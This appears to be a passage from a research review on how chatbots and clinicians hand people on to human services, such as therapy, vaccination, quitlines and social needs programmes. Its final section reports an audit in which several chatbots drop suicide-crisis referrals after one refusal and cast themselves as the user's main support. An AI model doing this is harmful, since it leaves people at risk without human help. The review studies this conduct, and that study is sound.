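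The same comparison is a weak test of direct booking, because only patients who answered all the questions could book in the chatbot. They waited 15.0 days for an assessment, compared with 20.2 days for those who skipped questions, but dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups. Fewer than 700 patients skipped questions, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

### What NICE concluded about therapy chatbots

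The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, has reviewed Limbic and a similar chatbot from Wysa. NICE's *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies to pre-assess people* (2025) reports that more than 90% of people completed a self-referral through Limbic, and that Limbic's users were more likely to attend an assessment and treatment than people who came by other routes. The report's summary gives no attendance rates for either group.

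The 90% is a completion rate, which NICE uses to mean the share of people who finish the chatbot's questions. Someone can do that without ever speaking to a therapist. Wysa's completion rate was 91.2% where the chatbot was the only way to self-refer online, but 69.1% to 72.5% in three case studies where an ordinary form was also available. Some of the people who left the chatbot may have used the form instead.

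Limbic may bring in people who would otherwise not have come. According to NICE's report, referrals from Asian patients rose by 39% at services with Limbic and by 8% at services without it. For Black patients, the increases were 40% and 4%. In Habicht and colleagues' analysis of users' comments, people from gender minorities and bisexual people were more likely than others to mention not having to talk to a human. A chatbot might therefore help some people take the first step, even when the next step is talking to a person. However, these figures count referrals, not attendance, and a person who was relieved not to speak to anyone may find the assessment call difficult.

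NICE's *Committee discussion* notes that most of the evidence on both chatbots came from the companies or from studies with mainly company-affiliated authors, and asks for more data on completion rates. In July 2025, NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allowed the NHS to use both chatbots on condition that services collect more evidence. One of the randomised trials then under way compares two versions of Limbic, so it can't show whether the chatbot gets more people into therapy than an ordinary web form does.

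### A vaccine chatbot for parents

The best evidence that talking to a large language model can lead people to talk to a professional comes from a trial on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, and gave parents of girls in half of the classes access to a chatbot for two weeks. None of the girls had been vaccinated against HPV or had an appointment for it. The chatbot used GPT-4 but took its facts from a database that public health experts had checked.

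| Within two weeks | Chatbot group (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked a vaccination | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% (17 girls) | 0.1% (1 girl) |

These rates exclude 633 parents who dropped out or whose follow-up surveys the researchers couldn't use. If none of them had consulted anyone, the rates would be 39.6% and 14.2%, still a large difference. Hou and colleagues counted all consultations, whether or not the chatbot had suggested one, so the 49.1% doesn't measure how often parents followed a referral. But it is evidence that a good chatbot answer doesn't always replace a conversation with a human.

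The chatbot may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group a link to it every four days. These messages also reminded them about the vaccine, and the other parents got none. Parents also reported their own consultations and bookings, and those who had spent two weeks in a vaccine programme may have been more inclined to report some action. The researchers verified the vaccinations in official records, but there were only 18 vaccinations.

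In the main result, 7.1% of the chatbot group and 1.8% of the others had vaccinated or booked, but most of these were bookings. It is unclear how many of those parents kept the appointment. Families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most parents preferred cost about $183 a dose and often had a waiting list of six months or more. Two weeks was too short to see what happened to parents who joined the waiting list.

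The chatbot group had about 14 bookings or vaccinations for every 100 consultations, and the usual-care group had about 10. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came before the consultation. After parents spoke to a professional, the cost and the queue probably held back both groups.

The chatbot seems to have worked without changing many minds. At the end of the trial, about 70% of parents in both groups were willing to vaccinate their daughter, slightly fewer than at the start. Parents' knowledge of HPV improved a little with the chatbot. The share with high confidence in the vaccine rose by 5.1 points with the chatbot and 2.5 points without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parents asked the chatbot most often about safety and side effects, then about age and eligibility, and many asked about cost, scheduling and where to get the vaccine. Some willing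 parents may only have needed answers to these questions, or a reminder, to contact a clinic.

Parents could choose between an expert-style chatbot, which gave detailed answers with references, and a warmer, nurse-style one. Of those who used the nurse-style chatbot at least once, 9.6% booked or got a vaccination, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert-style one. Because parents chose which chatbot to use, those who tried the nurse-style one may already have been keener on vaccination.

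### Choosing the right service in the first place

Following through helps only if the person goes to the right place. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people choose where to go. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and asked what the patient should do. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and three doctors had agreed on the best one for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

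About 43% of the answers about where to seek care were right, and participants who had an AI model did no better than those who didn't. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. If the participants had been real patients and had all gone where they said they would, the completion rate would have been 100%, but fewer than half would have reached the right level of care.

When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the models, they chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Sometimes the person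 didn't take up a good suggestion from the model.

Some of the models' mistakes would have kept people who followed the advice from reaching help. In one conversation, a model told a participant in Britain to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

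The models in the study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024. Current models are much more capable and should make fewer mistakes like these, so the 43% is a poor estimate of how users of today's chatbots would do. But even a stronger model can't use a symptom the user hasn't mentioned. A chatbot could reduce that problem by asking for missing details before recommending a service, as NHS 111's call handlers do with their set questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms from a written description, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and take the advice more seriously.

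### What the higher completion rates had in common

Completion rates after AI eye screening were highest in Thailand and China, where the comparison groups, whose images humans had graded, also had the highest rates. Most patients in those groups attended, so the local service may matter more than the software. The Chinese rates were high even though they cover only two weeks, so patients there must have been able to get appointments quickly.

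Patients also seem more likely to go when they have a specific reason, such as their own positive test result, than when they get general advice that everyone with diabetes needs an eye exam. But this can't be the whole explanation. In Thailand, the software couldn't read 58% of the images, and the programme referred those patients too. Many of the people counted in the 89% may therefore have gone to a specialist because of an unreadable photograph rather than a sign of disease.

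In several of the studies, patients also had help booking or remembering their appointments. The US primary care clinic phoned patients to arrange the appointment, the Thai programme sent reminders a few days before it, and Limbic's users could book during the conversation. None of these studies tested this help separately, so trials of human referrers are better evidence of whether it increases attendance. The help isn't always necessary, since more than half of the Rwandan patients who got an immediate result attended without it.

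A general chatbot can't photograph a retina, but it can often be more specific than "consider seeing a doctor" by explaining which of the user's symptoms is concerning and how soon someone should examine it. Booking the appointment is harder because the clinic has to give the chatbot access to its calendar.

All of these studies took place in health care, so applying them to legal, debt, housing or government advice takes some guesswork. A tenant with an eviction notice already has a specific reason to see an adviser, and a deadline. A chatbot would probably help that tenant most by finding an adviser who is available before the hearing and, if the tenant agrees, sending the adviser the details of the notice.

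## Whether a warm handoff works better than giving out a number

People are far more likely to connect with a service if it calls them than if they have to call it. In a trial at ten Houston clinics, 7.8% of smokers enrolled with a quitline, a phone service that helps people stop smoking, when the quitline called them first. Only 0.6% enrolled when clinic staff gave them a card and encouraged them to call. A warm handoff can work even better if the person gets the help during the handoff itself. It is much less clear whether a brief introduction makes people more likely to come back for a later appointment. Two studies of patients' records found no overall difference.

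### When the quitline makes the call

*Ask-Advise-Connect* (Vidrine, Shete and colleagues, 2013) reports the Houston trial, which ran from February to December 2011. Staff at all ten clinics asked patients at every visit whether they smoked, and briefly advised smokers to quit. Staff at five randomly chosen clinics then offered smokers a referral card, while staff at the other five offered to connect smokers to the quitline. Each day, those five clinics sent the quitline the names and phone numbers of smokers who agreed, and the quitline called them within 48 hours.

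The clinics using direct referral identified 2,052 smokers and the others identified 1,611, so the two rates amount to roughly 160 and 10 enrolments. Vidrine and colleagues describe this as a 13-fold increase. The increase looks smaller in absolute terms, at about one extra enrolment for every 14 smokers, and more than nine in ten smokers at the direct-referral clinics still didn't enrol. But the rates are based on every smoker the clinics identified, including those who didn't want to quit or turned down the call. The rate was presumably much higher among people who agreed to the call.

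The odds of enrolling were 11.6 times as high with direct referral, but with only ten clinics, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5 to 24. Even 5.5 would be a large effect. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Automated Smoking Treatment for People With HIV*, a trial protocol from the team that developed the method, cites another trial in which enrolment rose 30-fold. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now recommends the approach, according to the University of Utah's *Improving Tobacco Cessation Program Utilization*.

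The 0.6% is also a reason for caution about signposting, because the card clearly didn't work well even in a trusted setting. These patients had just heard the advice from staff at their own clinic, yet the rate was almost the same as the share of displays that led to a call in Onie and colleagues' search advert campaign. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since many smokers don't want to quit.

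### Handing over the phone

People can still drop out of a direct referral between agreeing to a call and answering it. Many hospitals fax smokers' details to a quitline, which contacts and enrols fewer than half of them, according to *Using “warm handoffs” to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge*. That paper is the protocol for a trial at two large Kansas hospitals that compared the fax with a live transfer. For one group, staff called the quitline from the patient's bedside, handed over the phone and left the room. For the other group, they faxed the patient's details on the day of discharge.

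In the results, published in 2016, 99.6% of patients in the warm handoff group enrolled, compared with 59.6% in the fax group. This is the clearest evidence that a warm handoff can beat a direct referral. The patients were unusually willing, since the trial only took smokers who planned to stay off cigarettes after leaving hospital, so the 99.6% shouldn't be compared with the 7.8% from Houston. The warm handoff also cost the hospital less, at $5.77 per patient compared with $9.41. The protocol set aside about 5 minutes of staff time for the handoff, because the quitline took over the counselling, and about 20 minutes for the fax group's bedside session.

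Six months later, however, tests confirmed that 25.4% of the warm handoff group and 25.3% of the fax group had stopped smoking. The extra enrolments had no detectable effect on quitting. One possible reason is that the fax group got more counselling from hospital staff and was more likely to report using medication to stop smoking after discharge (32% against 25%). Another is that patients who enrol because someone has just handed them a phone may be less committed than those who enrol by answering a call at home.

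Another hospital trial, summarised by NAQC, an association of quitlines, had a similar result. It compared help joining a quitline with standard brief advice. In the group that got the help, 65% completed the quitline's first call and about 43% went on to a coaching call, but 24% of each group said they weren't smoking six months later. The rates may have been the same partly because the comparison group also got some help.

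Hospitals can also avoid the handoff. *Health system-based care associated with better treatment use* (Gomes and Pratte, 2022) summarises a trial with 1,409 hospitalised smokers. In the three months after discharge, patients whose own health system continued their treatment used more treatment than patients referred to a quitline, and more of them stayed off tobacco.

### Referrals for food, childcare and other needs

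Clinics in the United States increasingly ask patients about problems such as hunger, debt and poor housing, and refer them to charities or public programmes. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* (Ruiz Escobar, Pathak and Blanchard, 2021) reviewed 35 studies of such referrals. Four compared signposting with more active referral and reported how many people reached a service.

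| Study | What the more active group got | More active group | Signposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, early education (randomised) | Direct referral | 41% | 18% |
| Boston, families with infants (randomised) | Contact details and help at the clinic | 39% | 24% |
| Colorado, food aid (before and after) | Direct referral | 75% | 5% |
| Six clinics, partner violence (not randomised) | Contact details and an advocate at the clinic | 21.4% | 17.4% |

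The Seattle trial is the most useful of these because direct referral was the main difference between the groups. It involved 246 children from low-income households who might benefit from Head Start, a public early education programme. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the gain was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 27.

In the trial's direct referral group, 50 children connected with the programme and 31 of them attended, compared with 22 and 14 in the signposting group. So a little over 60% of the children who connected attended in both groups, and direct referral doubled attendance just by getting more families in touch. Families who needed a call from the programme seem to have been about as likely to use it as those who made the call themselves.

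The Colorado figures show a larger difference but are much weaker evidence. They come from one programme before and after it changed its referrals. *Hunger Free Colorado* (2018), published by the Center for Health Care Strategies (CHCS), a US policy organisation, describes the change. At first, clinicians at the health care company Kaiser Permanente gave patients who were short of food a written referral to a charity's hotline, and 5% of these patients contacted it. Clinicians then began asking for consent to share the patient's details, and the charity called the patient, usually within 48 hours. Uptake rose to 75%.

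The programme had no comparison group and made several other improvements over the years, including training for clinicians. The two percentages may also be shares of different groups. The 5% is a share of all patients who said they were short of food, but CHCS doesn't state what the 75% is a share of. If it covers only those who agreed to a call, the change could be much smaller than it looks. In another study in the review, at six clinics in Pennsylvania, only 32 of 122 patients who said they were short of food (26%) agreed to a direct referral. If the same share agreed in Colorado, 75% of them would be about 20% of all patients short of food, which is still four times the original rate.

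A conversation with the charity didn't usually lead to food benefits either. In *Hunger as a vital sign*, Luetum reports that Kaiser Permanente referred 1,600 Colorado households to the charity in 2017, and that 103 of them (6%) enrolled in SNAP, the main federal food benefit. The charity referred ineligible people to food pantries, so the 6% doesn't count other kinds of help. Households that wanted SNAP also had to complete a second step after the referral, as patients in social prescribing do.

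The study of partner violence shows the same problem. Clinics in the more active group had an advocate on site, and 32.8% of the women there connected with an advocate, compared with 4.4% in the other group. But women in the more active group were not detectably more likely to use the outside services on the referral list, so the advocate doesn't seem to have led many of them to further help. They did report fewer depressive symptoms than the other women, so the advocate may have been worth having anyway.

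Ruiz Escobar and colleagues rated the Boston trial as having an unclear risk of bias and the other 34 studies as having a high risk. Those 34 include the Seattle trial, where the people recording the outcomes may have known which group a family was in. Rates from different studies are also a poor way to compare types of handoff, because some services are easier to use than others. At one health centre and two school clinics in Texas, 71% of patients redeemed a written "prescription" for food at a local pantry, which is only signposting. Of the patients whom a Bronx clinic referred to a community health worker, 43% ended up using a service, but most services are harder to use than a food pantry that is open and has food to give away.

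### Introducing a patient to a therapist

Some US clinics with therapists and family doctors in the same building use warm handoffs, hoping that patients who have met the therapist will find it easier to come back. In two studies, patients who had this introduction were no more likely to attend than those who hadn't.

*Depression Treatment Uptake in Integrated Primary Care* (Horevitz, Organista and Arean, 2015) examined the records of 431 Latino patients at a clinic in Napa, California, whose doctors had referred them for depression treatment. Within two months, 78 of the 153 patients with a warm handoff (51%) had attended a first appointment, compared with 150 of the 278 with an ordinary referral (54%). The type of referral made almost no difference among Spanish speakers, but a warm handoff was associated with much lower attendance among English speakers. For an English speaker with insurance,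 the study's model implies an attendance rate of about 68% after an ordinary referral and 36% after a warm handoff. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the study included only 82 English speakers.

Horevitz and colleagues then interviewed 16 of the patients, nine of whom had a warm handoff in their records. Four of the nine found it reassuring. Their doctor had talked to them about depression and explained what the therapist could do. The other five described it as neutral or unpleasant. Three of these five had been introduced by a medical assistant, and they tended to feel confused or frustrated and unsure why the doctor hadn't dealt with their depression.

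*Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues, 2018) covered a larger sample, 2,690 patients at Boston Medical Center. About a fifth of them had a warm handoff, and 40% of all patients attended their first appointment. After adjusting for several diagnoses, the wait and other differences, the researchers found that the odds of attending were almost identical with and without a warm handoff. The true odds with a warm handoff could plausibly be anywhere from 21% lower to 18% higher.

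Neither study assigned patients to a type of referral, so a real benefit could be hidden. Pace and colleagues point out that doctors may save introductions for the patients they think are least likely to attend. But in a chart review of 197 patients at another urban clinic, more patients attended after a warm handoff (45%) than after a standard referral (24%). That study didn't assign patients either, and doctors may have introduced the ones who seemed most interested.

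These studies also set a harder test for introductions than the quitline trials did. In Boston, the front desk booked an appointment with a therapist in the same hospital for patients who had no introduction, instead of just giving them a phone number. The null result therefore suggests that an introduction adds little to a booked appointment, but it doesn't show whether an introduction works better than giving out a number.

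The studies also counted success differently. In Kansas, a patient who took the phone could enrol immediately. In Napa and Boston, patients with a warm handoff had already met a therapist, sometimes for a short session, and the researchers counted whether they came to the next appointment. By the definition of completion used here, many of these patients had completed the referral during the handoff, although the introduction did not improve the rate at which they returned.

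The one randomised test of an introduction by video, *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* (Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes, 2023), asked 560 Canadian students to imagine themselves in an online appointment with their doctor. Each student then watched the doctor either introduce a psychologist on the call, book an appointment with the same psychologist, or refer them to an outside service. Students who saw the introduction rated themselves more likely to accept the referral (odds ratio 1.42) and to continue treatment (1.87) than those referred to an outside service.

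Those two groups differed in more than the introduction, because the psychologist in the first video also worked at the doctor's own clinic. Students who saw only the booking were somewhat more likely than the outside-referral group to say they would continue (1.34), so the introduction can't account for the whole 1.87. Nobody in the study had to attend anything. People on Koko predicted their own behaviour badly, so these answers are weak evidence that a live introduction in a chat or video call would work.

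### Offering someone to help with the search

A navigator does much the same job as a link worker, and follows up until the person gets help or runs out of options. The largest test of navigators is the Accountable Health Communities (AHC) programme, which ran from 2017 to 2023 and screened more than a million people on US public health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that ran the programme, gives the results in its *AHC Final Report*.

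In one part of the programme, CMS randomised people who had at least one need, such as food or housing, and had been to an emergency department at least twice in the past year. Everyone got a list of local services matched to their needs, and one of the two groups was also offered a navigator. About six months later, a survey of some participants found that similar shares of both groups had resolved their needs. CMS calls the evidence mixed on whether navigators connected more people to services. *Evaluating the Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model*, by Abt Global, a firm that worked on the evaluation, reports "only moderate increases" in connections.

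Navigators may have had too few services to connect people to. They told the evaluators that some communities couldn't meet the demand, and that it was hard to keep track of which organisations had room. If a housing programme is full, a navigator can get more people to apply without getting more people housed. The comparison group's list was also better than most signposting, because it was matched to each person's needs.

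Even so, offering people a navigator seems to have reduced health care spending by 3% for those on Medicaid and 4% for those on Medicare, according to Abt Global. CMS suggests that navigators may have done this by earning people's trust, reminding them about medical appointments and solving part of a problem, for example by arranging a lift to the doctor. A programme that judged its navigators only by completed referrals could have missed this benefit.

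A smaller randomised trial in Ruiz Escobar and colleagues' review, covering 1,809 families at two hospitals in San Francisco and Oakland, had more encouraging results on whether people's needs were met. After four months, families who had worked with someone at the hospital reported an average of 0.39 fewer unmet needs, while families who had only received information reported 0.22 more. The trial studied parents with a child at the hospital, whereas the national programme selected frequent users of emergency departments, whose problems may have been harder to solve.

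### Starting treatment before the person leaves

Emergency departments can sometimes start treatment immediately and refer the patient on to continue it. In a 2015 trial, D'Onofrio and colleagues randomly assigned 329 patients with opioid dependence to a referral, a brief intervention, or an immediate start on buprenorphine, a medicine that treats opioid addiction. According to the summary in *Routes of non-traditional entry into buprenorphine treatment programs*, patients who started buprenorphine were significantly more likely to be in addiction treatment 30 days later. The difference remained at two months but was gone at six months and at a year.

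Starting medicine immediately got more people to continue with care elsewhere, which an introduction to a therapist did not do. They probably continued because they had already felt the medicine work and needed more of it. A chat with a therapist may not offer such an obvious benefit.

Results in ordinary practice have been positive but smaller, mostly because few patients get the medicine. *Implementation Facilitation to Promote Emergency Department–Initiated Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder* followed four emergency departments before and after they received help with offering buprenorphine. The share of patients who started it rose from 0.5% to 14.6%, and the share in treatment after 30 days rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. In the department where nobody started the medicine in either period, the share in treatment fell, but the difference was only a few patients. *Emergency Department Access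 to Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder* covered 464 patients, of whom 86% received the medicine and 50% were in treatment a month later. Those who received it were about twice as likely to be in treatment, but they may have been the ones who wanted it.

Patients who have already started treatment still need a good referral. In Alberta, emergency departments started patients on buprenorphine and referred them to a clinic that would see them the next day without an appointment. *Buprenorphine/naloxone initiation and referral as a quality improvement intervention* reports that only 271 of the 572 people referred (47%) attended a first follow-up visit, but it also found that 67% of patients were still filling prescriptions for this kind of medicine 180 days after the emergency visit. Some of those who never came to the clinic had presumably found a prescriber elsewhere.

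### Which part of the handoff matters

Every active handoff combines several changes, so it is hard to know which of them a chatbot developer should copy. The best-tested change is who makes the first contact. This was the main difference between the groups in Houston and Seattle, and it had a large effect in both cities. But the Houston quitline also called within 48 hours, and staff asked smokers whether they wanted the call. Agreeing was a small commitment that might have made some people more likely to follow through. A trial could test this by asking everyone and then having the service call only half of those who agree.

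Delay is probably important too, but none of these trials changed delay alone. Pace and colleagues found that time to the appointment was the strongest predictor of attendance, and that attendance was highest for same-day appointments. This is partly because a patient who sees the therapist straight away is already in the building. Patients with early appointments may also have been in greater distress. The Kansas trial eliminated the delay, but its patients also didn't have to answer a call from an unfamiliar number.

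There is even less evidence on whether a fixed appointment time helps. All the Boston patients had one, so we can't tell from that study what it adds. In Napa, seven of the 16 people interviewed mentioned forgetting the appointment, getting the time wrong or having the clinic move it, which suggests that booking a time helps less if nobody sends a reminder.

The parts that make a handoff warm, a named person and the trust a doctor passes on, have the weakest support. Six of the seven Napa patients who described a close relationship with their doctor attended, compared with two of the other nine. But Horevitz and colleagues chose these patients to cover a range of experiences, so they aren't a representative sample. Trust in the doctor may also have mattered more than the introduction. To separate the two, a clinic could randomly vary whether the patient's own doctor or an assistant makes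 the same introduction. Fountaine and colleagues came close to isolating the introduction, but they compared each type of in-clinic referral with the outside referral and didn't report comparing the two in-clinic types with each other.

### Choosing a handoff

If help can wait a day or two, direct referral has the best evidence and is usually the option to build first. It requires consent, which many people will refuse, and a chatbot user may have to give up their anonymity to accept. People who decline a referral should still get the number.

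None of these trials involved people in a suicidal crisis, for whom a call within 48 hours may come too late. Dash, McNamara and colleagues (2025) argue in *Social prescribing for suicide prevention* that people at risk of suicide need a warm referral because they are often isolated and may find it hard to trust a service. That is plausible, but the argument is based on expert advice and research into trust and isolation, not on data about how many people reach help through a warm referral. The stronger reason for a live transfer in a crisis is that the person reaches someone before they can change their mind about seeking help.

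Live handoffs also take staff time. Valentine, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment*, describe a large New England hospital that keeps half of its therapists' time unscheduled so that they can meet patients whom doctors want to introduce. The hospital has the equivalent of seven full-time therapists, so this leaves the equivalent of three and a half for booked appointments. If patients then wait longer for those appointments, the introductions could lower attendance. A crisis line that already has people on duty doesn't face quite the same choice, but it still needs enough of them to answer.

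| Type of handoff | Urgency it suits | Consent needed | Main cost | Evidence that it raises completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signposting | Any, as a fallback; rarely enough by itself | None | Keeping the details correct | The baseline in most trials, with 0.6% enrolling in Houston |
| Direct referral | Help that can wait a day or two | To share contact details | Staff at the service to make the calls | Strong: large gains over signposting in randomised trials in Houston and Seattle |
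| Warm handoff to help that starts at once | A crisis, or someone who may be hard to reach later | To talk to the helper now | A helper who is free at that moment | Good for willing smokers, from one randomised trial; untested here for suicidal crises |
| Warm handoff before a later appointment | Help that can wait, if the appointment is soon | To meet the helper | Therapists' unscheduled time | Weak: no overall gain in Napa or Boston, but neither study was randomised |
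| Navigator | Several continuing problems | To share details and stay in touch | Paid staff for weeks or months | Mixed: moderate gains in connections at best, though health care spending fell |
| Starting treatment on the spot | Urgent problems that staff can begin to treat | To the treatment | Trained staff and a clinic to continue the care | Good for opioid dependence, from one randomised trial, but the gain had gone by six months |

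## How to word a referral and respond when it is refused

Chatbots nearly always refer users who mention suicidal thoughts to human help, but they differ in how they respond if the user refuses. In a September 2026 audit of 17 chatbots, one almost always stopped recommending outside help after a single refusal, while another usually continued through ten refusals. No study has tested which response leads more people to contact a human. Indirect evidence favours asking why the person is reluctant, addressing that reason and offering an easier step, but most of it is based on clicks, intentions or people's own accounts.

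### What chatbots do when a user says no

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. Each opened with a statement at one of three levels of severity: a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept refusing as long as the chatbot kept recommending help, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history to test whether the chatbot would return to the referral unprompted.

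Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Checking for that first referral would show almost no difference between these 17 chatbots.

The differences between chatbots appeared after the first refusal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash through an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still made a referral after the tenth refusal.

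The table shows eight of the chatbots, with the most persistent first. The three middle columns show percentages of each chatbot's replies after a refusal, and the other two show percentages of conversations.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to seeking help | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
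| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 100% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

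Chatbots that kept recommending help didn't always ask whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in every reply. Chatbots that dropped the referral sometimes returned to it after the subject changed. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 76% of conversations, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1.3%.

The less persistent chatbots more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80), but this behaviour was one of the harder ones to code. When Nepal and colleagues tried other language models as judges, one detected it less than half as often as the model used in the study.

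Chatbots rarely asked why the user didn't want help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal, 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. That figure excludes replies that guessed at a reason and addressed it, for example by mentioning that a service is free and confidential. It also mostly reflects the persistent chatbots, which gave up to ten such replies per conversation. GLM 5.3 asked somewhat more often, as the table shows, but still not in most of its replies.

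Severity affected how long chatbots persisted less than the choice of chatbot did. On average, chatbots persisted through 3.01 refusals after a user expressed a wish to be dead and 4.27 after a user stated an intention to act. Severity made more difference after the subject had changed, when the share of conversations with a new referral rose with severity from 40.0% to 68.4%.

The audit included five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Most of that decline was in two OpenAI model lines, where persistence fell by about half. Both Claude lines started near zero, so they could not fall much. Gemini Flash's persistence fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but more than half of that drop came from conversations that ended with a blank reply.

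In four of the five lines, including both of OpenAI's, the newer version asked about barriers less often than the older one. The newer versions therefore mostly hadn't replaced repetition with better questions, a change that could have made the fall in persistence an improvement.

### Why persistence is not completion

No human users took part in the audit, so it can't show whether any of these replies would have led someone to help. The simulated user refused whatever the chatbot wrote, even if the reply would have persuaded a real person to call, so a chatbot could score ten without a completed referral.

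The script could also give a good reply a score of zero. If a chatbot responded to the first refusal only by asking what made it hard to call, and didn't mention a person or service again, the script could count the referral as dropped, even though that question might be the best way to get the person to reconsider the referral.

The script gave the user no age, history or circumstances, and its refusals never softened, whereas real people explain themselves and change their minds. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the hidden instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the ChatGPT or Gemini app may behave differently. A language model coded the content of the replies, and one human checked 100 of them. These limits cast more doubt on any ranking of which chatbot is safest than on the finding that chatbots differ, because the differences are so large.

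### Whether to keep asking

The best reason to raise a referral again is that a first refusal often isn't final. On Koko, many people who doubted they would use a crisis service later reported trying one. Some people are also glad afterwards that the chatbot insisted. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing and wished he had listened earlier. However, he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow than it would be for many others.

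Most of the professionals supported referring people to human care, even though they knew a referral could hurt the person. One compared giving out only a crisis number to "hanging up" on the person. Another thought the risk of someone feeling abandoned was worth taking because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's advice.

The argument against repeating a refused referral is that it can drive people away without giving them a new reason to call. Some people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues felt dismissed when a chatbot kept directing them to a helpline. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, because he already knew he could. Another avoided 988 because it had once checked her location and she feared a visit from the police. Repeating the referral wouldn't have helped either of them. *Even GPT Can Reject Me*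 (2025) also reports that some users experienced scripted crisis messages as outright rejection.

A user who feels rejected can also switch to another chatbot, as one interviewee did when she moved to Gemini after ChatGPT declined to engage with her. If a suicidal user did the same, the first chatbot couldn't raise the referral again, and the next one might be less careful. These accounts come from a few people, many of whom had a bad experience to report, so they can't show how often repeating a referral backfires.

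Some of the harm may come from ending the conversation rather than from the referral itself. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes a test in which 43 therapists and trainees played clients who disclosed one suicide risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. The model nearly always encouraged them to reach out to someone, but invited them to keep talking in only 14% of replies. It was about one sixth as likely to do so at the seventh disclosure as at the first. Most of the chatbots in the 2026 audit offered to continue, so developers can build a chatbot that refers people to help and keeps talking with them.

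Until a study randomly varies how chatbots respond to a refusal and follows the users, a reasonable default is to raise outside help again in different words. The chatbot can ask about the refusal once, continue the conversation, and return to the referral when something changes, such as the user mentioning a plan. Little evidence supports making nearly the same recommendation ten times. In the ResourceBot study, the app repeatedly sent people the same kind of message, and none reported using a crisis service in the follow-up surveys.

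### Help negation and what lies behind a refusal

People with stronger suicidal thoughts may be more likely to refuse a referral. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian university students and found that those with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to seek help from nobody. This pattern is called help negation. Among students with more symptoms of depression, suicidal thoughts were more strongly linked to avoiding help from friends and family and to seeking help from nobody.

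A presentation on gatekeeper training from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC, 2023) shows a similar gap among school students. Of those who had attempted suicide, 18% agreed that they would talk to a counsellor, compared with 38% of the other students, and 22% believed that a counsellor could help, compared with 47%.

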